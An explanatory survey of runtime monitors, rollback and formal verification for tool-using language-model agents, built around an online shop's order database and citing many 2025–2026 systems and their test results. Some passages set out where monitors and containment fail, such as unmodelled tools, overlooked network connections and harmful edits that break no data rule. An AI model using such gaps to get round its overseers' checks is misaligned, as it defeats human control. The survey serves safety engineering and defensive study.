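Suppose an online shop gives an agent access to its order database. The shop's safety requirements are that it must never permanently lose an order, let customer data reach outsiders, or let money go to the wrong account.

| Action | Class | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Count last month's orders | Harmless | Nothing to undo |
| Put wrong delivery dates on 200 orders | Reversible by backup | Restoring the old dates |
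| Delete all the orders | Reversible by backup | Restoring the orders |
| Send the customer list to an outside address | Irreversible | Nothing |
| Pay a refund into the wrong account | Irreversible | Nothing the shop controls |

The class of a deletion depends on something outside the command. For the first requirement, two facts determine the state:

| Orders in the database | Working backup | State | Way back |
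|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Trustworthy | None needed |
| Yes | No | Recoverable | Make a new backup |
| No | Yes | Recoverable | Restore the orders |
| No | No | Fatal (harm) | None |

If an agent deletes a shop's orders while the shop has a working backup, the shop can restore them. If the backup job failed three weeks ago and nobody noticed, the same command puts the shop in a fatal state. A monitor that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases. The monitor also has to check that someone can restore the orders from a backup, and it should stop the agent from deleting that backup while the orders are missing.

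Even a working backup may be incomplete. If the shop backs up its database at midnight, takes 40 orders an hour and loses the database at 3 p.m., the backup is missing 600 orders. Backups also expire. If the shop keeps each one for 30 days and nobody notices until day 31 that the agent has corrupted some old orders, the last good copy is gone. The shop has moved from a recoverable state to a fatal one without any further action, so here too it has limited time to detect the error, though it has weeks to do so.

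*Parallax* (2026) proposes a design in which the system saves the current state of a file or database before every destructive change to it. That would close the 15-hour gap in the shop's backups, but it wouldn't help with the last two actions in the first table. *Parallax* acknowledges that sent emails and requests to other companies' services may be impossible to reverse, and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

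### Recovery after an effect has left the system

Some external effects can be partly undone, such as a flight booking that can be cancelled for a fee. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has a person record in advance how each tool's effects can be undone. Before the agent acts, a monitor searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the effect. Each step gets a score from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible), and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.3, the booking scores at most 0.7. The monitor blocks any action that scores below 0.8, so it would block this booking.

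One test of the monitor used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. Task scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four of six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores often fell for the better models, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. The score measures task completion, not how much harm the monitor prevented. A large drop is unsurprising when a monitor judges actions by whether they can be undone and ignores whether the customer asked for them.

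Restoring an agent can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment. Its context no longer includes the payment, so it pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares systems for such problems. ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible effects that a restored agent has to respect, but someone must first have identified those effects as irreversible. Planarian saves local state and records a compensating action for each remote change, which works only if that action exists and succeeds. Neither system removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached an outside service.

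Most agents have much less protection than this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that rollback of external effects such as payments was rarer still. If an agent acts on a memory that later turns out to be false, most of the surveyed systems can't list the decisions that need repair.

### Monitors that follow written rules

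The simplest monitors check each proposed action against rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money (trigger) to someone outside the family (condition), the monitor asks the user to confirm (response). It can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or ask the model to reconsider.

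Researchers tried 25 rules on 750 requests for risky code. The agent attempted to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 unflagged cases, 58 came from two categories, and in those 58 the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. Excluding those 58 cases, the rules caught 333 of 364, or 91%. However, the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

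For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in the test, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds, which is negligible in runs that last 10 to 25 seconds. The short delay and small drop in completion are encouraging, but the results are less encouraging about unforeseen dangers, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks. When a language model wrote the rules from a tenth of the examples, they caught 87% of the remaining risky code. Some of its rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples, and one banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant.

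Many rules concern the order of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of requiring approval for an object before any irreversible action on it. To enforce this, the monitor needs a record of approvals that the agent cannot forge. The monitor in *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't rely on the agent's claims about approval. It takes its facts from the company's database and its own log, and blocks the action if a fact is missing. Each user confirmation covers one specific action, once. The monitor also logs each action before carrying it out and doesn't automatically retry one whose outcome is unknown, which protects against double payments.

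Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean and proved that the monitor permits an action only if the rules do. They tested five models on τ²-bench, with 278 tasks each. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions in 28 of the 1,390 runs without the monitor, and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the monitor explained its refusals, though that drop could be due to chance, and to 68.9% when it didn't explain them.

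*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also reports perfect conformance, using a method that applies rules while the model is still writing its action. A correct monitor should score 100% on its own rules, so the score is little evidence that the rules cover what matters. A language model that judged the LeanGuard runs against the full written policies still found violations in 6.5% of runs, compared with 9.7% without the monitor. Some of these reported violations were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that the researchers had not formalised.

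Even a correct rule can give the wrong answer if the facts change between the check and the action. An agent might see one item left in stock, but another customer could buy it during the 20 seconds the agent spends composing an order. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested three kinds of monitor that check again at the moment of writing to a database. All three prevented every unsafe write in the test, with a typical delay of 0.10 to 0.68 milliseconds. The equivalent problem is much harder for a car, because traffic can't be held still during a check the way a database's contents can.

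### Language models as monitors

Handwritten rules cover only the situations their writers thought of. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents and to work out which facts hold in a given situation. Software then checks the rules and combines the results, weighting some rules more than others. The monitor accepts an action if taking it appears about as safe as not taking it, or safer.

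On about 3,000 recorded runs across six kinds of website, the monitor correctly judged whether a run was safe about 91% of the time. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs and took 31 to 34 seconds per run. It did less well when the researchers used it to advise a working agent. The share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51% on a software-development site and from 68% to 81% on a map site, so almost half the completed tasks on the development site still broke a rule. One likely reason is that the monitor gave the agent feedback and left it to correct itself.

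A monitor that misses one violation in ten can be useful when mistakes are reversible, but it is much too weak by itself for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent attempts a wrong payment once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses a tenth of those attempts. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would then make one wrong payment a day on average.

False alarms often occur in the tasks where an agent is most useful. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a model to check each action before the agent takes it. In a manual review of 307 false alarms, 44% came from harmless uses of sensitive tools. A user who wants an agent to send files to a colleague may often run into such false alarms.

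### Trying a command on a copy

Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, runs a command in a disposable copy of the computer's files and holds back any network requests, so it doesn't have to predict what the command will do. It records what the command did, checks this against the policy, and keeps or discards the changes. A self-driving car can't use this method because it can't undo a turn.

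Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. Suppose a company wants to keep its list of servers private but allows the agent to publish a status report. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list into it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because it marked the report as sensitive when the agent copied the list into it. The mark follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

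The tracking is deliberately cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing information from the first, even if their contents are unrelated. In two sets of programming tasks, it blocked every attack within its scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other.

Even if all 344 attacks in the tests had been within Tether's scope and it had missed none, that would show with 95% confidence only that its miss rate was no higher than about 0.9%, assuming future attacks resemble those tested. Tether can't follow the effects of database queries or background programs in detail, and some attacks that involve them are outside its scope, though it can block such interactions altogether. This is a serious limitation for the shop's agent, which works mainly through a database. Tether also can't stop a harmful action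 that breaks no rule about data or access, such as adding a subtle error to a program the agent is allowed to edit.

### Steering the agent to recovery

Most of these monitors respond to danger by refusing the action, which prevents a violation but can leave the agent stuck. *AgentGuard* (2026), a monitor for programming agents, made 55 of 300 test runs less useful. Its developers say the main remaining challenge is helping the agent continue safely after an intervention.

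Refusal can also be harmful when a situation is already getting worse. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the method behind Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to language-model agents. They define failure by its outcome in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. V is again the smallest future margin to failure if the agent does its best to avoid failure from now on. Nobody can compute V on a grid for states described in text, so they train a small language model to estimate it by trial and error in a simulator. The same model supplies the recovery action.

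In the shopping test, the agent has to get a cart below $50 before checkout and can remove only five items. Suppose the cart holds five items at $15 and five at $8, for a total of $115. Removing the five expensive items leaves $40. If the agent removes two cheap ones first, the lowest total it can then reach is $54, by removing three expensive ones. The agent can no longer succeed after the second removal, although checkout is still three steps away. Software agents can therefore be in fatal states before any harm occurs, just as cars can.

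The trained monitor, ReGuard, succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well with no special training, so the shopping test says little about the method. A simulated driving task, in which the agent steered from text descriptions, separated them more clearly:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with full knowledge of the simulator | 85.2% | 13.2% |
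| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Pairing it with a good recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because the monitor usually intervened after recovery had become impossible.

ReGuard is still far from a guarantee. It failed in almost a fifth of the driving runs and detected only 56% of the actions from which it would fail to recover. Its training also needs a simulator that reliably detects harm. Building one is feasible for a shopping cart, but nobody has one that can predict whether an email will damage a business relationship.

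*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent prepare for recovery before it acts, by writing a plan with branches for what it may discover along the way. For example, a plan for cancelling a flight might look up the booking, check whether the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and then cancel or decline. The Dafny verifier checks that every step has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every branch follows the airline's rules. If the rules also required checking that the passenger hasn't already flown, the verifier would reject this plan, and the agent would have to repair it before carrying it out.

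A monitor still checks each action as it happens, because the agent may depart from its plan and some checks may not have succeeded. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent can use the plan to find another. On 207 tasks with four models, the agents never broke the formal rules, while the best alternative method complied 93% of the time. Their task completion rate was also 5 to 44 percentage points higher, depending on the model and task set. Safety and usefulness can improve together when an early mistake would make the task impossible to finish. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the same effect from blocking alone, when the blocked action would have silently corrupted the data.

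### Guaranteed safe AI

Soteria proves something about one plan in a small, well-described world. David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
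- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose that, in the world model for the shop's database, the agent wrongly deletes the orders in at most one task in 1,000, and restoring them then fails at most one time in 100. The guarantee would be that the shop permanently loses its orders in at most one task in 100,000. If the agent's account can also delete backups, and one wrong deletion in ten takes the backup with it, the true limit is about one in 9,000. The calculation would still follow from the model, but the model would be wrong because it leaves out the agent's access to backups.

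Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal is close to Sifakis's correctness at design time, and his objection that models of the environment aren't faithful enough is stronger for software agents. A car's surroundings obey known physics, whereas an agent that sends emails affects the world through other people's decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model only needs to cover the effects that matter to the specification, in as much detail as the use requires. Where the effects are uncertain, it should include too many rather than too few.

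Treating everything unknown as dangerous is sound for safety, but it can prevent agents from completing harmless tasks. A second set of LeanGuard tests used 199 tools and attackers who tried to mislead the agent, which had permission to read data but not to change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, success stayed at about 75%. In attack runs, 13% of the blocked actions used tools whose effects the monitor couldn't model, such as general computer commands. A world model this cautious therefore works well for a narrow job but badly for the open-ended work that makes these agents attractive.

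Writing the specification may be harder still. Some attacks in the same tests caused harm through what the agent told the user, such as medical advice that ignored an allergy. A monitor of tool use has nothing to block in such cases. A specification that covered them would have to define harmful advice in a form a verifier can check, a problem similar to defining "a person directing traffic".

Proofs and monitors both depend on containment, which means that the agent can affect the world only through channels the engineers know about. LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if every consequential action passes through the monitor. Tether relies on the operating system, the file copy and the network filter, and its developers do not try to cover flaws that would let a program escape from them. If the builders of a supposedly isolated test environment overlook an internet connection, the agent may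 reach systems that no one included in a world model, even though a proof assistant still accepts the proof.

Engineers can make such an error less serious by limiting what the agent could do if containment failed. An agent without payment credentials can't spend the shop's money directly, and one with a read-only database account can't use that account to delete the orders. Backups under a separate account that the agent can't use would let engineers restore deleted orders even if the monitor missed the deletion.
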